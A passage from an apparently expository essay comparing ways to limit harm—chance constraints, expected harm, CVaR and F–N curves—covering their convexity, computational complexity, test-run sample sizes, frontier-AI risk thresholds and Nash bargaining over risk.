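Suppose a second policy halves each of these probabilities. It is clearly safer, but its expected harm and CVaR are also infinite, so neither measure distinguishes the two policies. A chance constraint does, because the probability of more than 100 injuries falls from 1% to 0.5%.

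No accident can injure more people than there are, so a real calculation would have some upper limit. Capping severity at M injuries makes expected harm 1 + ln M and CVaR99 100 × (1 + ln(M/100)), as long as M is above 100:

| Cap on injuries | VaR99 | Expected harm | CVaR99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 7.9 | 330 |
| 1 million | 100 | 14.8 | 1,021 |
| 8 billion | 100 | 23.8 | 1,920 |

The cap makes the two policies comparable again, and at every cap the second has half the expected harm of the first. But the figures depend on the cap. Raising it from a thousand injuries to eight billion triples expected harm, even though accidents with fewer than a thousand injuries are as likely as before. An analyst with data only on these smaller accidents can't check the part of the distribution that causes the increase.

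A cap also makes expected harm and CVaR insensitive to severity above it, as a chance constraint is above its threshold. If severity is capped at 200 injuries, an accident with 2,000 counts the same as one with 200. The version of B with a 0.2% chance of 2,000 injuries has an expected harm of 4 without the cap, twice that of A, but only 0.4 with it, so B appears safer than A. Its CVaR95 falls from 80 to 8 and also drops below A's.

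People may introduce a cap on harm without thinking of it as a decision about safety. For example, fitting injuries to Dalrymple and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1 requires a cap. An agreement could state the cap openly and use a separate chance constraint to limit the probability of harm above it. Capped expected harm would then cover ordinary accidents, and the chance constraint would cover disasters.

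### A limit for every severity

A frequency–fatality curve, or F–N curve, shows how often accidents kill at least N people, for every N. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph and require the whole curve to stay on or below it. Using probabilities and counting injuries instead of deaths, the requirement is

Pr(L ≥ x) ≤ g(x) for every x > 0

This is a family of chance constraints, one for each severity. The function g sets the tolerance at each severity, so nobody has to choose a single threshold.

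Suppose g(x) = 2/x, so the tolerance is 10% for at least 20 injuries, 1% for at least 200 and 0.1% for at least 2,000. A just passes, with a 10% chance of 20 injuries. B fails because its chance of 200 injuries is 2%, and C fails because it always injures five people, while the tolerance for at least five injuries is 40%. If B's accident injured 2,000 people, its 2% chance would be 20 times the tolerance instead of twice.

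This limit line is similar to a limit of 2 on expected harm, but looser. Any policy with an expected harm of at most 2 stays within the line, because a chance above 2/x of at least x injuries would by itself add more than 2 to the average. An even draw between A and B also stays within the line, with a 6% chance of at least 20 injuries and a 1% chance of at least 200, but its expected harm is 3. Expected harm can be much higher when harm comes in many sizes, and it is infinite for a policy that follows the line at every severity.

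A steeper line avoids this. With g(x) = 40/x², the tolerance for 20 injuries is still 10%, but it falls to 0.1% for 200 and 0.001% for 2,000. Any policy within this line has an expected harm below about 13. The steeper line also reflects a stronger aversion to disasters, because an accident ten times as large has to be a hundred times as rare. People negotiating an F–N limit therefore still have to agree on how much worse a large accident is, and they express that judgement in the slope of the line.

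### What frontier-AI thresholds limit

In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks from their most advanced models. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), the companies may define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards, deployment setting or other factors. A company can therefore keep the promise without stating any probability or amount of harm.

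Some thresholds are set in terms of compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses one to identify models that need closer scrutiny. Compute may indicate what a model can do, but it doesn't measure harm, so a compute threshold doesn't correspond to any of the three encodings.

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Raman and colleagues found such thresholds in frameworks that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2023 and 2024. They call capability an imperfect proxy for risk and note that these thresholds can contain an implicit risk tolerance. A capability threshold is closest to a chance constraint with an unstated tolerance. It also distinguishes severity only as above or below a cutoff, so a model that could help kill a thousand people and one that could help kill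 a million may cross the same threshold. A framework with several levels, each requiring stronger safeguards, would be closer to a coarse F–N curve.

Raman and colleagues recommend that developers estimate both the likelihood and the severity of harm and decide which combinations are intolerable. This has the form of an F–N limit. They also recommend a margin of safety, because estimates for rare or unprecedented catastrophes can span a very broad range and may not clearly separate tolerable from intolerable combinations.

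Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies are choosing risk tolerances that democratic institutions should set. They point to nuclear power, for which the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a limit of about one death per year for every 10,000 people. This is a limit on expected harm, so in a town of 1,000 it would allow either one death every ten years or one accident every 10,000 years that killed everyone, since both average 0.1 deaths a year. Khlaaf and West distinguish this individual risk from societal risk, the probability of an event with many deaths, and report Starr's view that democracies use both.

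| Threshold | What it limits | Nearest encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computation behind a model | None |
| Capability | What a model can do | Chance constraint with an unstated tolerance |
| Likelihood combined with severity | Probability of harm at each severity | F–N curve |
| Starr's limit for nuclear power | Each person's yearly risk of death | Expected harm |

AI standards have not settled which measure to use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) draws on an international safety guide that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. That definition doesn't determine how to combine the two, since expected harm, CVaR and an F–N curve all use both. The paper also gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. Taken literally, this is a worst-case requirement that allows no probability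 of death from a single failure but doesn't cover two failures at once.

None of the thresholds in the table limits CVaR. To calculate it, a developer needs to know how harm is distributed across the worst cases, while a capability test needs only a pass-or-fail result.

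## Convexity, computation and the cost of a certificate

A developer working under a limit on harm has to find the best policy within the limit and convince other people that the policy meets it. The running example has only three policies, so a little arithmetic is enough to find the best one. Real systems have settings that vary continuously, and the search is much easier if the permitted settings form a convex set.

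### Why solvers need convexity

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as is true of a disc but not a ring. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. When a solver minimises a convex function over a convex set, a point that no small step can improve is the best point overall, so the solver can make small improvements and stop when it finds no more.

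A chance constraint can destroy this property. Suppose a controller has to fix a setting x before it knows the conditions. With probability 45%, only settings of at most 1 are safe; with probability 45%, only settings of at least 2 are safe; and with probability 10%, every setting is safe. The tolerance is 50%.

A setting of 1 or less causes harm with probability 45%, and so does a setting of 2 or more. Any setting between 1 and 2 is wrong in both conditions and causes harm with probability 90%. The feasible set, meaning all settings that meet the limit, therefore consists of two separate pieces. If the operator would ideally choose 1.8, the best permitted setting is 2. A solver that starts at 0 and moves in small steps towards 1.8 stops at 1, which is four times as far from 1.8 as 2 is, without detecting that a better setting exists.

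CVaR depends on the size of losses as well as their probability. Let the loss be x − 1 in the condition that requires a low setting, 2 − x in the condition that requires a high setting, and −1 otherwise. A positive loss is harm, and a negative loss is a safety margin.

| Setting x | Probability of harm | Expected loss | CVaR50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0.35 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 90% | 0.35 | 0.5 |
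| 2 | 45% | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 45% | 0.35 | 1.7 |

CVaR50 falls until x reaches 1.5 and then rises, so the settings within any limit on it form a single interval or an empty set, which is convex either way. A limit of 0.9 permits every setting from 1 to 2. A limit of 0, the natural counterpart of the chance constraint, permits no setting. The setting with the lowest CVaR50 nearly always causes a small loss and never a large one, so it is also one of the settings most likely to cause harm.

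CVaR is convex in x if the loss is convex in x under every possible set of conditions. In the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the expression t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/(1 − α) is then convex in x and t together, and minimising over t preserves convexity. Expected harm is convex under the same condition, because an average of convex functions is convex. These results apply to settings like x, and the conclusions are different for lotteries over policies.

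Requiring the loss to be convex is a strong condition. Losses are generally not convex in the parameters of a neural network, so a developer who trains one can't count on a convex problem under any of the three measures. CVaR's advantage is greatest in planning problems with simple formulas, such as deciding how much reserve capacity to build.

### When a chance constraint is convex

A feasible set can also be connected but not convex. Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2022), in *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, give an example with nine scenarios, in which two quantities must both reach random levels with probability at least 60%. The values 0.75 and 1.25 suffice with probability 66%, and 0.5 and 1.5 with probability 70%. The values halfway between them, 0.625 and 1.375, suffice with probability only 46%.

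The best-known convex cases involve log-concave distributions. A probability density is log-concave if the graph of its logarithm never bends upwards. Such a density has a single peak, and its tails shrink at least exponentially. Examples include the normal, exponential and uniform distributions (Shen and Jiang, 2021, *Convex Chance-Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Ambiguity*).

According to lecture slides from Stanford, the probability of safety is a log-concave function of the settings if the random quantities have a log-concave density and the safe combinations of settings and random quantities form a convex set. If two settings are each safe with a probability of at least 95%, then so is the setting halfway between them, because the logarithm of its probability of safety is at least the average of the logarithms for the other two. The controller's problem lacks this property because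 its conditions form two separate clusters.

Modellers rarely know the exact distribution, so some require the limit to hold for every distribution within a set distance of their best estimate. Shen and Jiang use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that the feasible set stays convex for some types of constraint if the estimate is normal or log-concave. If the modeller uses the raw data as the estimate, the problem is non-convex and hard to solve.

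### Normally distributed harm

For normally distributed harm with mean μ and standard deviation σ, each measure is μ plus a fixed multiple of σ. The multiple for the 5% chance constraint is 1.645, because a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations with probability 5%. The multiple for CVaR95 is the average of a standard normal variable over its upper 5% tail, which equals the density at 1.645 divided by the tail probability, or 0.1031/0.05 = 2.063.

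| Limit of 50 on | Condition | Largest permitted mean if σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | μ ≤ 50 | 50 |
| VaR95 (5% chance constraint) | μ + 1.645σ ≤ 50 | 33.6 |
| CVaR95 | μ + 2.063σ ≤ 50 | 29.4 |

If harm is a weighted sum of normal quantities and the developer chooses the weights, the last two conditions are second-order cone constraints, a convex type that standard solvers handle efficiently. The chance constraint has this form only for tolerances up to 50%, because the multiple of the standard deviation is negative above that.

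A limit on CVaR95 is then equivalent to a chance constraint with a tolerance of about 2% at the same level of harm. Parties who agree that harm is normally distributed can therefore translate either requirement into the other and only have to negotiate the multiple. But injuries from rare accidents are far from normally distributed, as the policies in the running example show.

### Solving the general problem

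*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, a review by Geng and Xie (2019), distinguishes the difficulty of checking a proposed plan from that of finding the best one. Checking a plan can be hard because the probability of harm may depend on many random quantities at once. Both tasks are NP-hard, meaning they are at least as difficult as a large family of problems for which nobody has found an algorithm that stays fast as the problem grows. Unless such an algorithm exists, no fast method can guarantee a plan whose cost is within any fixed multiple of the lowest possible.

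These results concern the worst case, and solvers often succeed in practice. A common method replaces the distribution with N equally likely scenarios, such as past observations. Each scenario i gets a variable zᵢ that is either 0 or 1, and the solver may accept harm in a scenario only if it sets that variable to 1:

Lᵢ(x) ≤ M zᵢ for every scenario i, and z₁ + … + z_N ≤ εN

Here Lᵢ(x) is the loss in scenario i, where a value above 0 means harm, and M is large enough that the limit has no effect when zᵢ is 1. This is a mixed-integer program because some variables are continuous and others must be integers. In the controller's problem, the probabilities replace the equal weights and the budget becomes 0.45z₁ + 0.45z₂ + 0.10z₃ ≤ 0.50. The solver can drop the low-setting condition or the high-setting condition but not both, so it searches both pieces of the feasible set.

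With 1,000 scenarios and a tolerance of 5%, there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 scenarios in which the constraint may be violated. Solvers avoid checking them all by temporarily allowing fractional values of zᵢ. This gives a bound on the best possible result and rules out many choices at once. An unnecessarily large M weakens these bounds.

Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe how to reduce M. Suppose the scenarios require reserves of 100, 90, 80 and smaller amounts, and the plan may fail in two of them. The reserve must then be at least 80 whichever two those are, so an M of 20 is enough for the scenario that requires 100.

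The scenario approach avoids whole-number variables. The developer draws random scenarios and requires the plan to be safe in all of them. For example, a utility might build enough capacity for the highest of N observed demands. Demand will exceed this capacity more than 5% of the time only if all N observations fell below the level that demand exceeds exactly 5% of the time. The probability of this is 0.95ᴺ, which is below 5% when N is at least 59. A plan with more adjustable quantities needs more scenarios, because it can fit the sample more closely.

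This method is usually cautious. Setting capacity at the highest of 59 observed demands leaves an average probability of 1.7% that demand exceeds capacity, well below the 5% limit. In the controller's problem it fails completely, because a sample of any reasonable size contains both conditions and no setting is safe in both.

### CVaR as a convex substitute

Another approach is to replace the chance constraint with a convex requirement that guarantees it. Such a replacement is a convex inner approximation, because its feasible set is convex and lies inside the original one. The derivation in the Stanford slides takes four steps, with L again measured so that harm means L > 0:

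1. The probability of harm is the average of a step function that is 0 when L is at most 0 and 1 when L is positive.
2. For any positive number a, the function max(1 + L/a, 0) is never below that step.
3. If the average of this function is at most ε, the probability of harm is therefore also at most ε.
4. Multiplying by a and rearranging gives −a + E[max(L + a, 0)]/ε ≤ 0. The left-hand side is the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression with t = −a, so choosing the best a turns the requirement into a limit of 0 on CVaR at confidence level 1 − ε.

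Arkadi Nemirovski and Alexander Shapiro showed that CVaR is the least restrictive approximation of this kind. Any other convex, non-decreasing function that stays above the step function and equals 1 at L = 0 lies on or above a function of the form in step 2, so it allows no additional plans.

The CVaR approximation is the least restrictive of its kind, but it can still be much stricter than the original chance constraint. In a test problem on the slides with five decisions and ten random constraints, all the constraints had to hold together with a probability of at least 90%. The plan from the CVaR approximation met them all in 96% of 10,000 new samples and earned 3.60. Its failure rate was less than half of the permitted 10%, so a less cautious plan might have earned more. A plan that satisfied the constraints only on average earned 7.98 but met all of them only 3% of the time.

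The CVaR approximation can perform arbitrarily poorly when the chance constraint must hold for all distributions close to the data, as Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2022) show in *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*. It is exact, however, if the best plan is safe in every observation or if the tolerance is at most 1/N. They explain that the chance constraint depends on how far the observations are from becoming unsafe, while the CVaR version also depends on how far the unsafe observations lie beyond the boundary.

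Whether this extra caution is a defect depends on the aim. An operator who promised only to limit a probability must be more cautious than the promise required. But residents who care about severity benefit, because CVaR is the requirement they wanted and the chance constraint is an inferior substitute.

### The price of caution at high reliability

Planners often want tolerances far below 5%. In *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, Deo and Murthy (2025) show that the extra cost of using CVaR stays bounded as the tolerance shrinks, for a broad class of problems where planners have to provide enough resources, such as electricity capacity or ambulances. The extra cost depends on the tails of the uncertain quantities.

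With light tails, the relative extra cost disappears as the tolerance approaches zero. The normal distribution illustrates why, since the multiples of the standard deviation get closer together:

| Tolerance | Multiple for the chance constraint | Multiple for CVaR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 2.063 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 3.367 | 9% |
| One in a million | 4.753 | 4.948 | 4% |

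When demand has a heavy tail, CVaR requires more capacity than the chance constraint by a factor that approaches a constant as the confidence level rises. Suppose the probability that demand exceeds x is x^(−γ), where a smaller γ means a heavier tail. CVaR is then γ/(γ − 1) times VaR at every confidence level. If γ is 3, CVaR requires 1.5 times as much capacity as the chance constraint, and if γ is 2, it requires twice as much.

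Deo and Murthy also propose a simple correction, in which the planner solves the CVaR problem and then scales the whole plan back until the probability of failure reaches the tolerance. In the limit of high reliability, this gives nearly the lowest cost that the chance constraint allows. In their simulated transport network, it reduced the excess cost by 5 to 15 percentage points with light tails and by 50 to 120 points with heavy ones. Residents who asked for CVaR to limit severe accidents should reject this step, because it saves money by removing the extra protection.

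Guarding against errors in the model can cost much more than using CVaR. One common safeguard requires the limit to hold for every distribution within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one distribution differs from another) of the modelled one. In the same transport network, when demand had light tails, allowing for a small divergence raised costs by 33% at 95% reliability and by 120% at 99.2%. With heavy tails, the increases were 235% and 9,067%.

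The extra cost depends on which errors the planner guards against. If the planner trusts the distribution of each demand but allows the demands to be related in any way, the extra cost stays within a constant factor. A party who asks for a limit that is "robust to model error" should therefore specify the kind of error, because that can matter more than the choice between a chance constraint and CVaR.

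### Plans with many steps

In a Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step, the computational difficulty of a requirement depends on how harm arises. Complexity theorists measure this difficulty by how computing time grows with the length of the model's description. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length.

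Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, study the probability that a total cost stays within a budget. Their example has two steps:

- Step one costs 1 or 3 with equal probability, and nobody can influence it.
- In step two, the system chooses between a certain cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability.

The budget is 5. Always taking the certain cost of 3 keeps the total within budget half of the time, and so does always gambling. The best policy takes the certain cost if the first cost was 1 and gambles if it was 3, because another 3 would exceed the budget. This policy stays within budget 75% of the time, but its average total cost is 5.25, compared with 5 for always taking the certain cost.

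The best policy for a budget must therefore depend on how much of it has already been used. For expected cost, the amount already used makes no difference to the best next action. Tracking that amount can require a lot of computation relative to the size of the input, because a budget of a million takes only about 20 binary digits to write but allows a million different running totals.

*Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) gives results for CVaR. One setting assigns a value to each possible final state, much as the running example assigns 0, 20 or 200 injuries to each outcome.

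| Requirement | Model | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching an unsafe state | Policy to be chosen | Polynomial time |
| Expected total cost | Policy to be chosen | Polynomial time |
| Probability of exceeding a budget | Fixed policy, no loops | PP-complete |
| Probability of exceeding a budget | Policy to be chosen, no loops | PSPACE-complete |
| Probability that the total meets a combination of budget conditions | Policy to be chosen, loops allowed | EXPTIME-complete |
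| CVaR of the value of the final state | Policy to be chosen | Polynomial time |
| CVaR limits on several such values | Policy to be chosen | NP-complete |

PP-complete problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. EXPTIME-complete problems need exponential time in the worst case. For models with loops, Haase and Kiefer left open whether checking a single budget is as hard as checking a combination of budget conditions.

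A chance constraint can thus be easy or hard to check, depending on how it defines a harm event. If the event is entering a forbidden area, the check only involves the probability of reaching certain states. If the event is at least 200 injuries in total over a year, the check is harder because it also depends on the running total. The difference matters little in practice when the possible totals are small. For a limit of 200 injuries, a program can store the running total with each state, which makes a model with 10,000 states about 200 times as large. This method is infeasible if harm is a sum of money that the model records in pennies up to a billion pounds.

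The results for CVaR don't show that CVaR is easier than a budget, because they cover the value of a final state or a long-run average, not an accumulated total. An algorithm that minimises the CVaR of an accumulated total also has to track that total. Even expected harm loses its computational advantage when the plan has a deadline. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) proved in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* that finding the best policy for a fixed number of steps is EXPTIME-complete if the number is written in binary, which settled a question from 1987. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from having to keep a count, whether of injuries or of steps.

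### How many test runs does a claim need?

These calculations produce a certificate that holds only relative to a model. A developer without a trusted model can test the finished system instead. For example, the developer might want 95% confidence that the probability of a harm event in one run is below 0.1%.

1. If the true probability is p, then n independent runs are all free of harm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
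2. If p is 0.1% or more, this probability is at most 0.999ⁿ.
3. For 95% confidence, a system with such a p may pass the test at most 5% of the time, so 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05.
4. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

The developer therefore needs 2,995 runs without a harm event. As a rule of thumb, the number is 3 divided by the probability in the claim. For the tolerance of one in ten thousand in ARIA's sample specification, the developer would need 29,956 runs. If the plan allows one harm event, a claim of 0.1% needs about 4,740 runs.

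The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the developer settled on the system before testing it. If a developer tests 20 different systems, each with a harm probability of exactly 0.1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

Safe systems can fail the test too. Policy B has a 2% chance of an accident and meets a 5% limit. A test of that limit needs 59 runs without an accident, but B has only a 30% chance of achieving that. An operator who wants B to pass reliably needs a longer test that allows some accidents.

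Estimating a small probability takes far more data than showing that it lies below a limit. Deo and Murthy use Chebyshev's inequality, which is cautious because it makes few assumptions. Under this inequality, estimating a probability of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value with 95% confidence takes about two million runs, compared with about 384,000 under a normal approximation.

They also show that a planner can miss its safety target when it optimises using too little data. With 1,000 observations, the plans fell well short of the target whenever the tolerance was below 1%, and no target, however strict, produced a plan with a failure probability below 0.1%. A plan that fails once in 2,000 cases will often show no failures in 1,000 observations, which leaves the optimiser no basis for improving it.

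### Why severity needs a cap

Harmless runs can bound the probability of an accident but not its size. If 2,995 runs are free of injuries, the probability of any injury in a run is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Bounding expected harm or CVaR95 also requires a cap on how many people one accident can injure. If the cap is M, expected harm is below 0.001M. CVaR95 is at most 20 times expected harm, because the worst 5% of cases can't contain more than all of the harm, so it is below 0.02M. With M = 200, these bounds are 0.2 and 4 injuries.

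The same problem arises when some runs do cause harm. Hoeffding's inequality is a standard bound for averages. If harm always lies between 0 and M, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

E[L] ≤ (average harm in the test) + M √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

A bound for CVaR follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression, which is never below CVaR. If the tester fixes t in advance between 0 and M, the excess over t lies between 0 and M − t, so applying Hoeffding's inequality to it gives, with the same probability,

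CVaR_α(L) ≤ t + (average excess over t in the test)/(1 − α) + ((M − t)/(1 − α)) √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Both margins are proportional to a range that depends on M, and the margin for CVaR95 also contains a factor of 20. Suppose an operator wants to certify policy A at 95% confidence, and the test results match A's true averages exactly. For CVaR, the tester sets t at 20 injuries.

| Requirement | Runs if M = 200 | Runs if M = 2,000 |
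|---|---|---|
| At most a 1% chance of at least 100 injuries | 299 | 299 |
| Expected harm of at most 3 | 60,000 | 6 million |
| CVaR95 of at most 50 | 22,000 | 2.6 million |

The numbers are large partly because Hoeffding's inequality does not account for how rarely harm occurs. The tester can certify CVaR with fewer runs by using the fact that no run under A injures more than 20 people. If q is an upper bound on the probability of more than 20 injuries, CVaR95 is at most 20 + (M − 20)q/0.05. With M = 200, this bound is at most 50 if q is at most 0.83%, which takes only 358 runs with no accident above 20 injuries. With M = 2,000, it takes 3,953 runs. The choice of statistical method can therefore affect the number of runs needed for a certificate more than the choice of measure does.

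Every refinement still needs a cap on harm or some other assumption about the tail. The cap must be based on knowledge of the system's surroundings, such as how many people live within reach of an accident. If the only defensible cap were the world's population of about eight billion, certifying a CVaR95 of at most 50 in this way would take about 16 billion runs, while 299 runs would still support the claim about probability.

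## Turning the measures into utilities that parties can bargain with

A limit on harm rules some policies out. To choose among the rest, the parties also have to compare their gains and losses. In bargaining theory, they do this with utilities, numbers that rise as a party becomes better off. The operator's benefit can already serve as a utility, but the residents have to turn their concern about injuries into one.

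### Nash's bargaining problem

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) described a negotiation between two parties by a feasible set, which contains every pair of utilities they can reach by agreement, and a disagreement point, which is the pair they get without one. Nash assumed that the feasible set is convex because parties who can agree on either of two outcomes can also agree on a lottery between them. In his theory, a party's utility for a lottery is the weighted average of its utilities for the outcomes, so the lottery's pair of utilities lies on the straight line between the outcomes' pairs.

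Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, list the four axioms that a solution should satisfy:

1. Pareto optimality: both parties do not prefer some other feasible agreement.
2. Symmetry: if nothing in the problem distinguishes the parties, they get equal utility.
3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing agreements that the parties would not have chosen does not change their choice.
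4. Invariance: changing the unit or the zero of a party's utility does not change the agreement.

Only one rule satisfies all four. If the parties' utilities are u₁ and u₂ and the disagreement point is (d₁, d₂), the rule chooses the feasible agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Nash's proof starts by setting both disagreement utilities to 0 and choosing units so that the agreement with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible pair of utilities can then add up to more than 2. If one did, the line from (1, 1) to that pair would contain a point with a product above 1, and convexity would make that point feasible. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger symmetric set in which no pair adds up to more than 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality require (1, 1) to be the choice in the larger set. By the third axiom, (1, 1) remains the choice when the extra agreements are removed.

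In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects. Under the rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Jack also gave up his hat, Bill would gain 14 and Jack 3, and the product would fall to 42.

### Units, zeros and curvature

Suppose a machine can run at any level h from 0 to 10. At level h it injures h people a year for certain and earns the operator h units. Without an agreement, an old machine that injures 10 people and earns nothing stays in use.

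If the residents' utility is −h, they gain 10 − h and the product is h(10 − h), which is largest at 5 injuries. Measuring their utility in dozens of injuries divides every product by 12, so the product is still largest at 5 injuries. Adding a constant to the utility has no effect either, because the constant cancels when the residents subtract their disagreement utility.

Suppose the residents use the square of the number of injuries instead. Their gain is then 100 − h², and the product h(100 − h²) is largest at about 5.8 injuries. The residents get a worse agreement with the squared scale, even though both utilities rank outcomes in the same order when the number of injuries is certain. On the squared scale, going from 10 injuries to 5.8 already gives the residents two thirds of their largest possible gain, so a further cut in injuries would raise their gain by a smaller proportion than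 it would reduce the operator's.

One of the most frequently quoted results about bargaining, according to Volij and Winter, is that a party gets a smaller share when it becomes more averse to risk. They note that the result needs restrictive assumptions and can fail when the feasible agreements include lotteries.

*Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* acknowledges that Nash's solution can change with the utility function chosen for the same preferences, which may seem troubling at first. Expected utility theory largely removes the problem, because choices between gambles determine the utility function's curvature. Residents with the utility −h, where h is the number of injuries, prefer an even chance of 0 or 8 injuries to 5 for certain, because the gamble averages 4. With the utility −h², they prefer the 5 certain injuries, because their square is 25 and the gamble's expected square is 32. The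 two utilities therefore represent different preferences, and the residents can find out which one is theirs. A utility that doesn't average over lotteries needs some other justification for its curvature.

### Four utilities for one concern

The residents could use any of four utilities, each based on a measure from the earlier sections. A utility is linear in probabilities if its value for a lottery is always the weighted average of its values for the policies in the lottery. The table compares an even lottery between A and B with that average:

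| Residents' utility | A | B | Even lottery | Average of A and B | Linear in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if Pr(L ≥ 10) ≤ 5%, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| −Pr(L ≥ 10) | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.06 | Yes |
| −E[L] | −2 | −4 | −3 | −3 | Yes |
| −CVaR95 | −20 | −80 | −56 | −50 | No |

The negatives of the probability of a harm event and of expected harm are both averages of a fixed score for each outcome. They are therefore expected utilities, and Nash's theory applies to them without changes.

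If the residents' utility is pass-or-fail and the default policy breaks the limit, they gain 1 from any agreement that meets the limit and nothing from any other. For agreements that meet it, the product of the two parties' gains equals the operator's gain, so the product rule picks the one the operator likes best. Scoring a pass as 1,000 instead of 1 makes no difference, because that only changes the unit. If the default already meets the limit, no agreement can give the residents a gain, and Nash's theory doesn't apply because it assumes that both parties could gain.

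### CVaR under lotteries

CVaR is concave in probabilities rather than linear. If a lottery picks policy P with probability q and policy Q otherwise, its CVaR is never lower than the weighted average of the CVaRs of P and Q. The proof uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, in which CVaR is the minimum over t of t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/(1 − α).

1. For a fixed t, the expression is an average over outcomes, so it is linear in probabilities. Its value for the lottery is q times its value for P plus 1 − q times its value for Q.
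2. The value for P is at least the CVaR of P, because CVaR is the minimum. The same is true of Q.
3. For every t, the value for the lottery is therefore at least q × CVaR(P) + (1 − q) × CVaR(Q).
4. The CVaR of the lottery is the smallest of these values, so it is also at least that average.

Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, apply the same reasoning to every measure that is a minimum of functions linear in probabilities. Tselishchev (2019), in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall*, proved the result for CVaR using quantiles, then found that Pertaia and Uryasev had already published a shorter proof based on the minimisation formula. The CVaR of the lottery equals the average if the same t is best for both policies.

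Suppose one policy injures 50 people for certain and another injures 125 people with probability 2%. Both have a CVaR95 of 50, the second because (2 × 125)/5 = 50. An even lottery between them leads to 125 injuries with probability 1% and 50 injuries with probability 50%. The worst 5% of cases then include 1% with 125 injuries and 4% with 50, so the lottery's CVaR95 is (125 + 200)/5 = 65.

| Chance of drawing the policy with 50 certain injuries | CVaR95 of the lottery |
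|---|---|
| 0% | 50 |
| 1% | 59.5 |
| 3% | 78.5 |
| 50% | 65 |
| 90% | 53 |
| 100% | 50 |

When the policy with the rare accident runs alone, harmless cases make up three of the five percentage points in the tail. Adding even a small chance of the other policy replaces some of those harmless cases with cases that injure 50 people. This raises the tail average, so residents with a CVaR95 limit of 50 would accept either policy but reject every lottery between them.

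Limits on the probability of a harm event and on expected harm don't have this problem. Both measures are linear in probabilities, so if two policies meet the limit, every lottery between them does too.

### A bargain with two equally good answers

Because of this concavity, the utilities that the parties can reach may not form a convex set. Suppose the default has a CVaR95 of 100 and earns the operator nothing, and two other policies are available:

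| Agreement | Operator's gain | CVaR95 | Residents' gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 injuries for certain | 4 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 150 injuries with probability 2% | 5 | 60 | 40 | 200 |
| Even lottery between them | 4.5 | 70 | 30 | 135 |

The product is equal for the two policies and lower for every lottery between them, so Nash's rule doesn't select a single agreement. If the residents' utility were linear, the even lottery would give them a gain of 45, and its product would be 202.5, higher than that of either policy alone.

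Lotteries can still be useful compromises under CVaR. The even lottery between A and B has a CVaR95 of 56, which is worse than the average of the two policies' figures, 50, but still between the two. But a party that cares only about CVaR never needs a lottery, because no lottery has a lower CVaR than the best policy in it. Shapiro and Li mention that this kind of concavity helps prove that the best plan needs no randomisation.

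The parties could restore linearity by calculating CVaR separately for each policy and averaging the results. The even lottery in the earlier example would then count as 50 instead of 65. Averaging makes some sense if the parties draw once and announce the result, because afterwards the residents face a CVaR95 of 50 either way. It makes less sense if a service draws again for each request, because the draw is then one of the risks of using the service. Parties that combine CVaR with lotteries should specify in their agreement whether the measure applies before or after the draw.

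### Averaging harms and averaging probabilities

When a controller had to choose a setting, a limit on CVaR gave a convex set of permitted settings, while a chance constraint could split the set into separate pieces. The convexity result is reversed for bargaining parties because they average something different.

A lottery averages probabilities, whereas an investor who splits money between two positions averages the losses. If the 50 and the 125 in the example were losses in thousands of pounds, the investor could take half of each position. They would then lose 25 for certain and another 62.5 with probability 2%, giving a CVaR95 of 25 + 25 = 50, compared with 65 for the lottery. Tselishchev proves that a blend of positions never has a higher CVaR than a lottery with the same weights.

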